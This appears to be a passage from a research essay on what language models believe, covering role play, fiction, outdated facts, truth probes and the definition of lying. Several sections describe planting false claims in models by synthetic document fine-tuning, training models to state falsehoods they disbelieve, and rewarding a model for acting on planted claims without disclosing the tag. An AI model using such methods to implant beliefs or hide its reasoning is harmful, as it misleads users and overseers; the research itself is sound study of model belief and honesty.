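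One of the false beliefs they tested was that the Great Wall is visible from space. The model affirmed this claim just as much when the prompt called it Claude as when it used another name. The researchers point out that the model's earlier training text must have included this misconception. Training on twenty thousand documents that mention a myth, even ones that call it a myth, might strengthen it for every character. The claim about space is also less clearly false than the one about the Moon, so it is not an ideal test.

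### Playing a believer in the myth

Suppose a user tells an assistant to play someone who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, then asks whether it is, and the assistant says yes.

The instruction to play a part does not alter the weights. If they contained the astronauts' account before, they still do, but they must also contain the myth, because otherwise the model could not play the part. A researcher might try to find out which version the weights favour by deleting the instruction and asking again, but the assistant persona would then normally answer. The weights explain how the model can give both accounts, but they do not settle which one it believes until someone specifies which character's answers count.

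If the assistant is the believer, it is acting when it plays a character, and its own beliefs should still show when something real depends on them. Beckmann and Butlin mention that an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. The user could similarly interrupt the game to ask for a real photography plan. If the plan includes the wall, the assistant may believe the myth, or it may not have noticed that the game was over.

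The character believes the myth by definition, because the user invented a character who does. Knowing this helps predict the character's next line, but an instruction to act as if the myth were true would also help. The character would be a stronger candidate for holding the belief if the model defended the myth when challenged, relied on it in unrelated plans, and kept doing so without being told to. Training a model on 300 answers taught it to play Darwin but rarely produced that kind of commitment, though Open Character Training came closer.

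A conversation includes the user's instruction as well as the assistant's yes, so the best interpretation of the whole is that the speaker is pretending. In this case, treating the conversation as the believer gives the same result as treating the assistant as the believer. The results differ if nobody gave an instruction and the model drifted into affirming the myth, as in the conversation about chakras. An interpreter who looked only at the later part of that conversation could reasonably say that its speaker believed the myth, even though the assistant denies it everywhere else.

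A lie detector has to compare a statement with the beliefs of whoever made it. If it compared a character's statements with the assistant's beliefs, it would flag role play as lying whenever the two disagreed, but whether role play can be lying at all depends on what counts as an assertion. When the model has been explicitly given a role, the assistant's belief is the sensible one to measure. When the model's answers have drifted gradually over a conversation, a detector that used the assistant's belief from a fresh conversation might mistake a change of belief for a lie.

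## Fictional and invented claims

An assistant can talk about a fictional story without playing a character in it. If a user asks where Sherlock Holmes lived, it can answer "221B Baker Street" in its own voice, then say in the next sentence that Holmes never existed. Whether the first answer expresses a false belief depends on what it means.

### What a fictional sentence says

In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), David Lewis proposed that people who say "Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" usually mean "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street". They leave out the opening words because the context supplies them. Without those words, the sentence is about Victorian London, and it isn't true, because no such man lived there. (Philosophers disagree about whether it is false or, since the name refers to nobody, neither true nor false.)

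Mixing the two readings leads to bad inferences. Lewis had heard that the only building at 221B Baker Street was a bank. It doesn't follow that Holmes lived in a bank, because he has that address only in the stories and the bank stood there only in reality.

Lewis also needed a rule for what is true in a story, since the text leaves most things out. That Holmes lived nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo is never stated in the stories, but a map of London shows it. Lewis suggested picking the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ least from the real world. Whatever holds in those worlds is true in the story. A second version picks the worlds closest to what the author's community believed about the real one.

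The two versions can lead to different conclusions. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake climbed a bell rope to reach its victim, but Lewis cites an argument that this kind of snake can't climb ropes. Holmes got the case wrong under the first version, but he solved it under the second if Conan Doyle's readers did not generally know this about the snake. Anyone using the case to test language models would have to choose a version before marking the answers.

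Stories can also contradict themselves. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis proposed looking at each way of making the stories consistent and counting as true only what holds in all of them. By this rule, it is true that Watson was wounded, but not that the wound was in his shoulder or that it was in his leg. If two documents disagreed about a real soldier's wound, a hospital record might show which was right, but nothing outside the stories could settle where Watson was wounded.

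A model can deny that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street and still affirm that he lived there in the stories. It can have a credence near 0 in the first claim and near 1 in the second without breaking the laws of probability, because the second does not imply the first. Believing each claim would also lead to different choices. Someone who believed the first might look for Holmes in the 1891 census, while someone who believed the second could use it to answer a quiz question about the stories.

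A question that leaves out "in the stories" can make a model look less consistent than it is. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked nine models from 2023 four similar questions about each of 885 statements, including "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" No model was perfectly consistent. They assumed that the answers should always match, but for a statement about Sherlock Holmes, "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second could both be right.

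Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, avoided the ambiguity by asking about existence. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Is Sherlock Holmes real or fictional? It is" and used the probabilities of the next word to calculate

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The average p was 0.002 for 24 famous fictional names, including Holmes and Hogwarts, and 0.994 for 24 real counterparts, such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Eton College. Even a small model can therefore separate famous fictions from real things sharply when asked directly, although this doesn't test what the model treats as true within the stories. A truth probe may not make the same distinction, since the probes Ying and colleagues trained on facts about the world also worked on statements about Frodo.

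### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

Holmes is fictional, but models' training text contains a great deal about him. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked whether familiar fictional statements affect a model differently from invented ones that were not in its training text. The fictional statements included "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and the invented ones included "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They classed both kinds as neither true nor false, even when a fictional statement was true in its story, because they wanted to study truth in the real world.

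They first asked 21 models whether ordinary true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. Then they repeated the questions with 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of the prompt for the model to treat as true. The retraction rate is the percentage of initially accepted true statements that a model no longer accepted the second time. For example, a model that accepted 80 true statements at first and only 60 of them afterwards would have a retraction rate of 25%. The table gives the median rate across models in two subjects.

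| Statements at the start of the prompt | Retractions about cities | Retractions about word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in their stories | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with spellings like those of real words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spellings like those of fictional words | 53% | 67% |

Odd spelling is an unlikely explanation, since the inventions in the last row use much the same pairs of letters as the fictional statements. The difference between fiction and invention was smaller in a third subject, the uses of medicines.

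One explanation is that a model has learned that Bikini Bottom is fictional, so it can accept a statement about it without changing its beliefs about real places. It has no such context for Norminsk, which is invented, and a model told to accept a hundred such places may become less sure what counts as a city, or what the question means by "true". The retractions were not random, and often involved rare words or ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio.

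Dies and colleagues also looked for this effect in the models' activations. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then trained it again with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Of the true statements that the first probe had accepted, the second rejected under 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so the result shows only that a probe can group fiction with truth and still accept most of the true statements. The researchers measured how stable the models' judgements of true statements were, not whether the models believed the fictional ones.

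### How researchers plant a false claim

A model's training corpus usually contains some documents that identify Holmes as a fictional character. To study what happens when no document does so, researchers invent a claim and plant it by synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that taught a model what "Qwen3" believes. In Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, one of the planted claims is that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

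1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then write and revise them. The researchers used 40,000 documents per claim.
3. Put a fixed marker before each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these, the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
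4. Fine-tune a finished assistant to predict the documents.

The first step matters because a false claim has consequences that the model would otherwise have to infer. For instance, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a year might not last 365 days. The description can specify the length of a year before anyone writes a document.

The result is a controlled case of contradictory training text. The original corpus supports 350°F, and the new documents all support 450°F. The new documents are mixed with ordinary web pages, unlike the false texts that Churina and colleagues used.

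Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others in Llama 3.3 70B. One was a prompt asserting the claim, the most persuasive of 20 that Claude had written. The other was mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly so that the model connects a subject with a new fact.

### Three measures of belief depth

They tested whether a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training, a property they call belief depth. They measured it by generality, robustness and internal representation.

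Generality means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. The researchers asked models for code for a smart oven, the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents did well on such tasks, but mechanistic editing did badly. A model that had learned the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

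To test whether a model would keep a false claim when challenged, the researchers told it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the claim, and some tried to persuade Claude of it, while models that had only read it in a prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

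Slocum and colleagues tested how models represent planted claims internally by training an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applying it to those claims. After synthetic document training, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting had much the same effect on the probe, although models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim when challenged. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't distinguish a claim that a model will maintain when challenged from one it will give up.

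They also built a harder test. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They looked for any direction that separated true statements from false ones across 59 of the subjects, then checked whether it also separated them on the remaining one. The table shows the results for claims planted with synthetic documents.

| Kind of claim | Example | Use and defence of the claim | Harder probe |
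|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually passed | Missed all of them |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually passed | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually passed | Detected |
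| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

The success in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the model found many of those claims plausible before any training. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model on claims that those events had not happened.

Even if the harder probe detects a planted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was. It also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so a model may represent some planted claims a little like suppositions.

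The false law of gravity is the clearest example of the measures giving different results. One model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That model might have two stable answers, each triggered by a different kind of request. If so, there may be no single answer to whether it "really" believes the law.

### Side effects on other beliefs

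A planted claim can also alter beliefs that have little to do with it. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about one false claim, and then asked the copies again which things were real. The average probability the copies gave to famous fictional names being real rose only from 0.002 to 0.063. For names the researchers had invented, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, it rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The copies remained just as confident about real things.

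Training on confident documents about something false made the models more likely to accept claims as true, mainly claims about names they had not seen before. This fits the retraction experiment, in which familiar fictions also affected the models less than new inventions did. The effect is a problem for experiments that compare a planted claim with an invented one, because they assume the model has no belief about the invented claim, and the training may have given it one.

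Informal experiments on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters suggest that planted claims affect related beliefs unevenly. After training on the false baking instructions, a probe's average score for the claim itself rose by 0.38 in the larger model, but its score for 20 consequences of the claim barely moved. In the smaller model, the score for the consequences rose by 0.27. Planting false claims also narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods in the larger model, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This may not be because the claims were false, since training on mathematics also narrowed the gap, to 0.75.

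### Documents labelled as fiction

Labelling planted documents as untrue does little to stop a model trained on them from believing their claims, an effect that earlier researchers named negation neglect. Models follow these labels without trouble when they read them in a prompt. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested such labels on Qwen3-8B. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Text before and after each document explained that the events were wholly imaginary.

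The table shows how often the trained models treated the claims as false. The last column is for a method that changes the training and uses no labels.

| Subject of the documents | No label | Labelled as fiction | Edited gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented things | 7% | 12% | 94% |

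With labels, the average is about 9%, so labelling the documents did not help overall. The abstract gives about 91% for the edited gradient, but the four results in the last column average 88%.

Penman trained small networks, called Goggles, to adjust the gradient, which is the set of small changes that a training step would make to a model's weights. A copy of the model first answered questions about some documents with a prompt explaining that they were fictional. Penman then tuned the Goggles until a model trained through them gave similar answers without that prompt. The same Goggles also worked on documents they had never processed, and the trained model still learned what the documents contained but presented it as fiction. A second set of Goggles taught the model to attribute the claims to a safety test by Redwood Research, but it never volunteered this attribution when asked neutral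 questions.

Penman suggests that labels may fail because they are short compared with the documents. The training objective may be another reason, because a model can predict a labelled document equally well by learning "Sheeran won the race" or "documents with this label state that Sheeran won the race". Training on the new documents doesn't penalise the first, simpler lesson, because none of them is an unlabelled account of the race that names the real winner.

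Few of the Sherlock Holmes stories carry a warning that they are fiction, but biographies of Conan Doyle, reviews and encyclopedias all treat Holmes as a character. A model that took him for a real detective would predict those documents badly, which may be why Qwen3-8B gives Holmes almost no chance of being real even though labels fail. If so, a model learns that something is fictional mainly from how other documents treat it.

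Because the labels failed, it is more plausible that documents calling the Great Wall claim a myth could still strengthen a model's belief in it. But a debunking article usually argues against the claim throughout, whereas Penman's labels came only before and after documents that otherwise took the claim for granted. The wording of a label might also matter. In one informal experiment, attributing a document to a known fiction author worked better than calling it false, but the experimenter later explained this largely by differences in phrasing.

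### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

Synthetic documents are meant to change what a model believes. Developers can also train a model to give a false answer without changing its belief, and it might then give the same answers as a model that believes the false claim. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both kinds of model with the same false claims.

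Researchers chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B already accepted, including that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. For each fact, they collected two sets of false answers to the same kinds of question. For the first set, they told the model to answer incorrectly, for example as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the second, they described a world in which Remain had won and told the model that it knew this was true. They then deleted these instructions and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each set of questions and answers.

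All the resulting models stated the false claims. To find out how far each still believed the truth, the researchers used a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. If the true statements about the referendum average 1.5, the false ones average 0.5 and s is 0.5, the surviving belief is 2. A negative number means that the probe rates the false version as truer.

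Most of the models trained on the second set scored below zero, so by this measure they had adopted the false claim. The models trained on the first set more often kept the true belief and contradicted it. For 11 of the 12 facts, they also gave more harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions than the models trained on the second set. Among the models trained on the first set, the correlation between surviving belief and the rate of such answers was 0.96, excluding one exception, a claim about Pluto.

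This is some independent evidence that the probe measures something like belief. If it had found only a quirk of wording, its score probably wouldn't predict how a model behaves on other subjects. One possible explanation is that a model trained to contradict what it believes learns to be dishonest in general. But there were only 12 facts, and the two sets of answers also differed in style. Among models in which belief survived to the same degree, those trained on the second set gave harmful answers less often, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation.

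A second experiment in the same paper makes the probe harder to trust. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Models trained on worse answers became more harmful. In mathematics, harmful or malicious replies rose from 4% to over 60%. After this training, the models gave wrong answers in free writing but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The truth probe, however, separated the wrong answers from the truth less and less well. In the experiment on single facts, the probe had been the evidence that a true belief survived. Here its results suggested that the true belief had faded, while the multiple-choice answers suggested that it had not.

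### Whether a planted claim is a belief like any other

Suppose a planted claim passes every test: the model uses it, defends it and represents it the same way it represents true claims. If the model believes anything it learned by predicting text, the deceptive purpose of the documents is no special reason to deny that it believes this claim. A person who learns from a forged encyclopedia believes what it contains. Hofweber and colleagues would object that the training rewarded prediction and not truth, but that objection applies equally to the fact that Paris is in France, which the model also learned by predicting text.

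A better objection is that the tests may measure stubbornness rather than belief. Slocum and colleagues count a model as succeeding if it keeps its claim through four rounds of good arguments against it. But a cook who believed in baking cakes at 450°F would change their mind after burning a few, so a model that kept its claim whatever the evidence would be more stubborn than an ordinary believer. A fair test would compare the planted claim with a true one that the model found equally plausible before training. If the model gives up both under the same evidence, the planted claim behaves like a belief, but if it gives up only the true one, the training has produced something more like a fixed habit.

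Developers can also train a model to pass tests of belief. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims. Each document came after a special tag containing its claim, so that the model would later adopt any new claim placed in the tag. They then rewarded the model for acting on such claims without mentioning the tag. After two rebuttals, the original model still held a false claim in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the fine-tuned model and 55% after the reward training. The researchers warn that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the claims.

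They therefore also translated the activations of the middle layers into the words that those activations favoured, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. When the original model had just read a false claim in the tag, the average count was 0.534. In the model trained on tagged documents, it was 0.013, about the same as for a true claim. In models trained the usual way on a single claim, it was 0.006 for that claim. The trained models did not seem to be repeating claims that they internally marked as false, though they might mark them in a way that this method misses.

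The training on tagged claims was meant to make the model act on a claim only while that claim is in the prompt. A state like that belongs to the conversation rather than to the model. A claim planted with 40,000 documents is in the weights and shows up in every conversation, so it is a much better candidate for something the model itself believes.

No account of belief that could apply to a language model gives a good reason to treat plausible claims that pass all these tests differently from what the model learned in its original training. An interpretationist would find the same behaviour, and a representationalist would find an internal state that has much the same role. Obvious falsehoods differ, because models use them in some tasks and reject them in others. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F would be saying something it believes is false if it gave a user the correct temperature.

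## Outdated claims

Unlike the planted baking instructions, most reports that call Angela Merkel Chancellor of Germany were true when written. "Merkel is Chancellor" was true in 2015 and false in 2022, when Olaf Scholz held the office. Reports from the two years don't contradict each other if each includes its date.

### Beliefs about a particular time

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat a changing fact as a function that gives the right answer for each date t. For the German chancellorship since 2005, the function is

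- Merkel, if 22 November 2005 ≤ t < 8 December 2021
- Scholz, if 8 December 2021 ≤ t < 6 May 2025
- Friedrich Merz, if t ≥ 6 May 2025

A time-indexed belief is a belief that a claim is true at a particular time or over a particular period. A model can have a credence near 1 both that Merkel was Chancellor in June 2015 and that Scholz was in June 2022. It would contradict itself only if it had high credence that both were Chancellor at the same time.

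"Merkel is Chancellor" doesn't include a date, so it refers to whatever day the speaker believes is today. To answer "Who is Chancellor of Germany?", a model needs to know both who is Chancellor on which dates and what today's date is.

Dates do not settle every disagreement between old and new documents. The 2010 dietary guidelines and the June 2026 report disagree about moderate drinking. Researchers changed their view in between, but the effects of alcohol stayed the same, so at least one of the two documents was wrong when it appeared.

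Models connect facts with dates only roughly. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that were true for a limited period. "Barack Obama", for example, should be a more probable answer to "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than to the same question about 1998. The five best models passed 72% to 83% of such comparisons, but even the most reliable model passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts. On average across the models, an answer's probability fell gradually as the date moved away from the right period. This looks more like a rough sense of when someone held a post than a belief about exact dates.

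### Three causes of an outdated answer

Suppose that a model asked in 2026 names Merkel as the current Chancellor. There are three possible causes:

- The model never learned that anyone succeeded her, perhaps because its training text ends in 2020.
- It learned about her successors but answers with her name anyway.
- It has learned who held the office when, but is wrong about today's date.

Elbadry and colleagues studied the first cause most directly. They asked six fine-tuned models 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year, and compared each answer with a list of everyone who had held that post or owned that company. They sorted the answers into five main states. The table gives their examples from Llama 2 7B, whose training text ends in September 2022.

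| State | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete but once current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

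Each question names a year, so a mistake about today's date can't explain the wrong answers. Tom Wolf was still governor when the training text ended, so the model could not have learned about his successor. Thomas Tuchel had already left the football club PSG by then, so the model's answer was out of date even relative to its own training text. Dynabook changed owners before the end of training. The model may not have learned about the change, or may have learned about it and still answered with the old owner.

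Elbadry and colleagues also trained probes to recognise questions whose right answer had changed since the end of a model's training. They used only questions about years after training ended, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the year in the question. The probes ranked changed facts above unchanged ones in 83% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model. Methods that measure uncertainty or truth, including contrast-consistent search, averaged between 49% and 57%, where 50% is chance.

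This is surprising, since a model can't have read about a change that happened after its training. To check that the probes were not just responding to the questions, the researchers gave identical questions to pairs of models whose training text ended at different times. When someone new had taken a post between the two end dates, the model with the older text got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on when that model's text ended, so the probes differed as well as the models' activations.

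The probes' success does not show that a model believes its information is out of date. When the researchers removed a related direction from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed, and fewer than 10% changed in two other models. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it, and these models apparently made little use of this direction.

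### When a model has learned both answers

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, examined the second cause, which they call parametric temporal conflict. "Parametric" means that the conflict is in the model's weights and not in its prompt. A model has such a conflict if it meets two conditions:

P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)

P(new answer | question with a date) ≫ P(old answer | question with a date)

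A model has a temporal conflict about the chancellorship if it gives "Merkel" a higher probability than "Scholz" when asked who the Chancellor is, but ranks "Scholz" higher when the question begins "As of 2022". The definition uses the sign ≫, meaning "much greater than", but the researchers counted every case in which the new answer was more probable.

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each outgoing holder had to have served for at least 180 days, so that documents naming them had time to accumulate. The researchers then compared the probabilities that four base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, assigned to the old and new holders' names, averaged per token.

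A filter removed cases in which the model seemed not to have learned the new fact. It kept a case only if the model gave the new name an average log probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question, or about 5% per token. Between 28% and 66% of the cases passed, depending on the model. The filter is fairly lenient. A two-token name with token probabilities of 0.003 and 0.9 passes because their geometric mean is about 0.052, even though the name's total probability is under 0.3%. Some retained cases may therefore be plausible guesses.

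The smallest model showed a conflict in 4.1% of the retained cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did in 10.3%. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. The training data probably contained fewer documents about those new holders than about the people they replaced, and how often an answer appears in training affects how likely a model is to give it.

The researchers identified conflicts by checking that the wording "As of [date]" brings out the new answer, so that wording succeeds in every conflict. They therefore tried putting "In [date]:" before the undated question instead, and the new name overtook the old one in 61% to 81% of conflicts. An instruction to give "the current, most up-to-date fact" did the same in only 15% to 42%.

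Across all 8,746 cases, adding the date only slightly increased how often the models preferred the new holder, from about 46% to 47% of cases to 48% to 51%. In the smallest model, the date switched 2.4% of all cases from the old name to the new, but the reported totals imply that it switched about 1.9% the other way. Some of that model's apparent conflicts could therefore be random variation. The difference was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where 7.3% of cases switched to the new name and about 2.8% switched to the old one.

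These preferences also don't show what the models would write. When Hossain and colleagues let them answer freely in cases of conflict, no method got any model to name the new holder more than 21% of the time. The models often wrote something like "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President" instead of naming anyone.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the undated question whether a model had a conflict. It ranked conflicts above other cases in only 47% to 66% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Elbadry and colleagues built probes that did much better at a different task, recognising facts that had changed after training ended. A monitor based on these probes might detect that a model's information is too old, but miss an outdated answer that the model could have corrected from its stored knowledge.

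### Copying and steering activations

Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find out where in the model the date changes the answer. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the dated question and save the activations of the last token in one layer.
2. Run it on the undated question, but replace that token's activations in the same layer with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the model now prefers the new name.

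Patching at the best layer of each model reversed the preference in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The best layers were all late, such as layer 23 of 28 in both Qwen models and the last layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect. As in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, patching so near the end of the network may do little more than copy the answer, in this case the answer to the dated question.

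The researchers also steered the models on the undated question, in the direction of the average change that a date made to the activations. Any large enough change to the activations might alter the model's preference, so they compared this with steering by the same amount in a random direction. The table shows how often each method made the new name more probable.

| Model | Conflicts | "In [date]:" | Request for the current fact | Steering | Random direction |
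|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 248 | 78% | 28% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 79% | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 81% | 19% | 38% | 31% |

Steering succeeded in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for random directions. Hossain and colleagues conclude that a specific direction helps determine which answer the model prefers. The evidence for this comes mainly from the two Qwen models, since the advantage over a random direction was only five percentage points in Mistral and seven in Llama.

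### What year the model takes it to be

A model can also give an outdated answer because it is wrong about today's date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. One method uses verb tense. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a future year, with "will". The model's present is the first year for which present and future forms are more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, this was on average within about ten months of the end of the training text.

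The other way is to prompt the model for the current year. Two OLMo 2 base models were trained on text that ends in December 2023. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, and the larger model's averaged 2016. After fine-tuning, both answered 2023 to every prompt.

A model can state the current year correctly but use verb tenses that don't match it. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with a statement of the current year in its prompt, then replaced that year with each of 351 others between 1900 and 2250. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Among more recent models, Qwen3.5 27B did best on tense, with 53.3%, and it always stated the year correctly. An assistant can therefore tell a user that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 as the future, so the date it states is not enough to show what date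 it relies on elsewhere.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change repeatedly, such as the German Chancellor and the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They counted an answer as current if it was correct as of the date the training text ends. The base models gave the current answer to 4% of prompts, an older one to 81%, and an invented one to 15%. The fine-tuned versions refused to answer 54% of the questions.

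The verb tenses these same base models used implied current years of 2023 and 2024. If the models answered the questions as of those years, a wrong date does not explain why so many of their answers were outdated. A wrong date would explain more of them if the models answered as of 2011 and 2016, the years in their explicit answers about the date. The test included no versions of the questions that specified a year, so it also can't show how many of the current answers the models had learned.

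### A misreported belief or an unclear question

Some base models may prefer "Merkel" when asked who the German Chancellor is, but "Scholz" when the question begins "As of 2022". One could say that such a model believes the new fact and misreports it, because it has stored the handover, and anyone who knows that Scholz replaced Merkel knows that Merkel is no longer in office. People make similar slips, such as writing last year's date on a cheque in January. Hossain and colleagues favour this view, describing the new fact as present but "merely dispreferred".

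One could also say that the model has two true beliefs about different dates, and that the question does not specify a date. A base model often has to guess the date of the document it is continuing, and "Merkel" would be the right continuation of an interview from 2015. On this view, the model has not misreported its beliefs, and adding a date completes the question rather than uncovering a hidden belief.

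Patching and steering don't favour either view, since both views predict that activations from a dated question should push the model towards the answer for that date. Asking for the current fact is more informative. If the question were merely unclear, this should have cleared it up, but it usually failed, which seems to support misreporting. However, base models are not trained to follow instructions, and a model can't pick out the current holder without a settled view of what year it is. The OLMo 2 results suggest that base models may have no such view.

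A better test would first give the model today's date, check that it can repeat the date and say when Scholz took office, and then ask the undated question. If it answered "Scholz", the original question was probably unclear. If it still answered "Merkel", the missing date could not be the reason, and the researcher could then ask it to invite the current heads of government to a summit, without mentioning the chancellorship. An invitation to Scholz would suggest that the model believed the new fact and had misreported it, while an invitation to Merkel would suggest that it had not combined the date with what it had stored about the office.

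Such a test needs a control, because a date can influence a model's answer for the wrong reason. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models with an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. In one pair, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. Each version also carried its collection date, which has no bearing on where Harris played.

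Oh and colleagues asked about a day when the newer version was correct. When they swapped the two versions' collection dates, so that the older version's date matched that day, correct answers fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Telling the models not to choose by collection date did not remove the effect. The drop was over 92 points with invented records, so the effect does not depend on the models remembering the outdated answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages.

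These dates were in the prompt, but a date might also affect what the model recalls from training, by making it more likely to give names that often appear near that date. A researcher could test this by asking "This page was printed in 2022. Who was Chancellor of Germany in 2015?" If the model answered "Scholz", its answer to a prompt containing "As of 2022" would be poor evidence of a dated belief.

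So far, the better description of a base model is that it holds two beliefs about different dates and has been given an unclear question, because "is" doesn't refer to a particular day in a document of unknown date. Stating today's date in an assistant's prompt removes that ambiguity. If the assistant named Merkel as the current chancellor in 2026 despite having learned about Merz, it would be making a slip or misreporting what it believes. Whether that could count as a lie depends on what else lying requires.

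## What counts as a lie when the training text conflicts

An assistant that has learned that Friedrich Merz is Chancellor but names Angela Merkel as the current one contradicts something it believes. That alone does not make its answer a lie under the traditional definition. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) defines lying in this sense as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Mahon divides this into four conditions, which concern the statement, the speaker's belief, the person addressed and the speaker's intention.

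### Applying the definition to a model

Making a statement means expressing a claim in words or other conventional signs. A model does this whenever it writes a declarative sentence, but not when it leaves something out. An assistant might deceive a user without lying if it asked a question that assumed the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, or if it never mentioned the astronauts' account.

Jokes and lines in novels are statements too, so some philosophers require that a liar assert the claim, not just state it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that people assert something only if they think the hearer is justified in taking them to believe it. If a novelist publishes an invented story as fiction but hopes readers will take it for a true story in disguise, the novelist lies under the traditional definition but not under this stricter one. The stricter definition suits language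 models because much of what they write is fiction, dialogue or drafts for other people.

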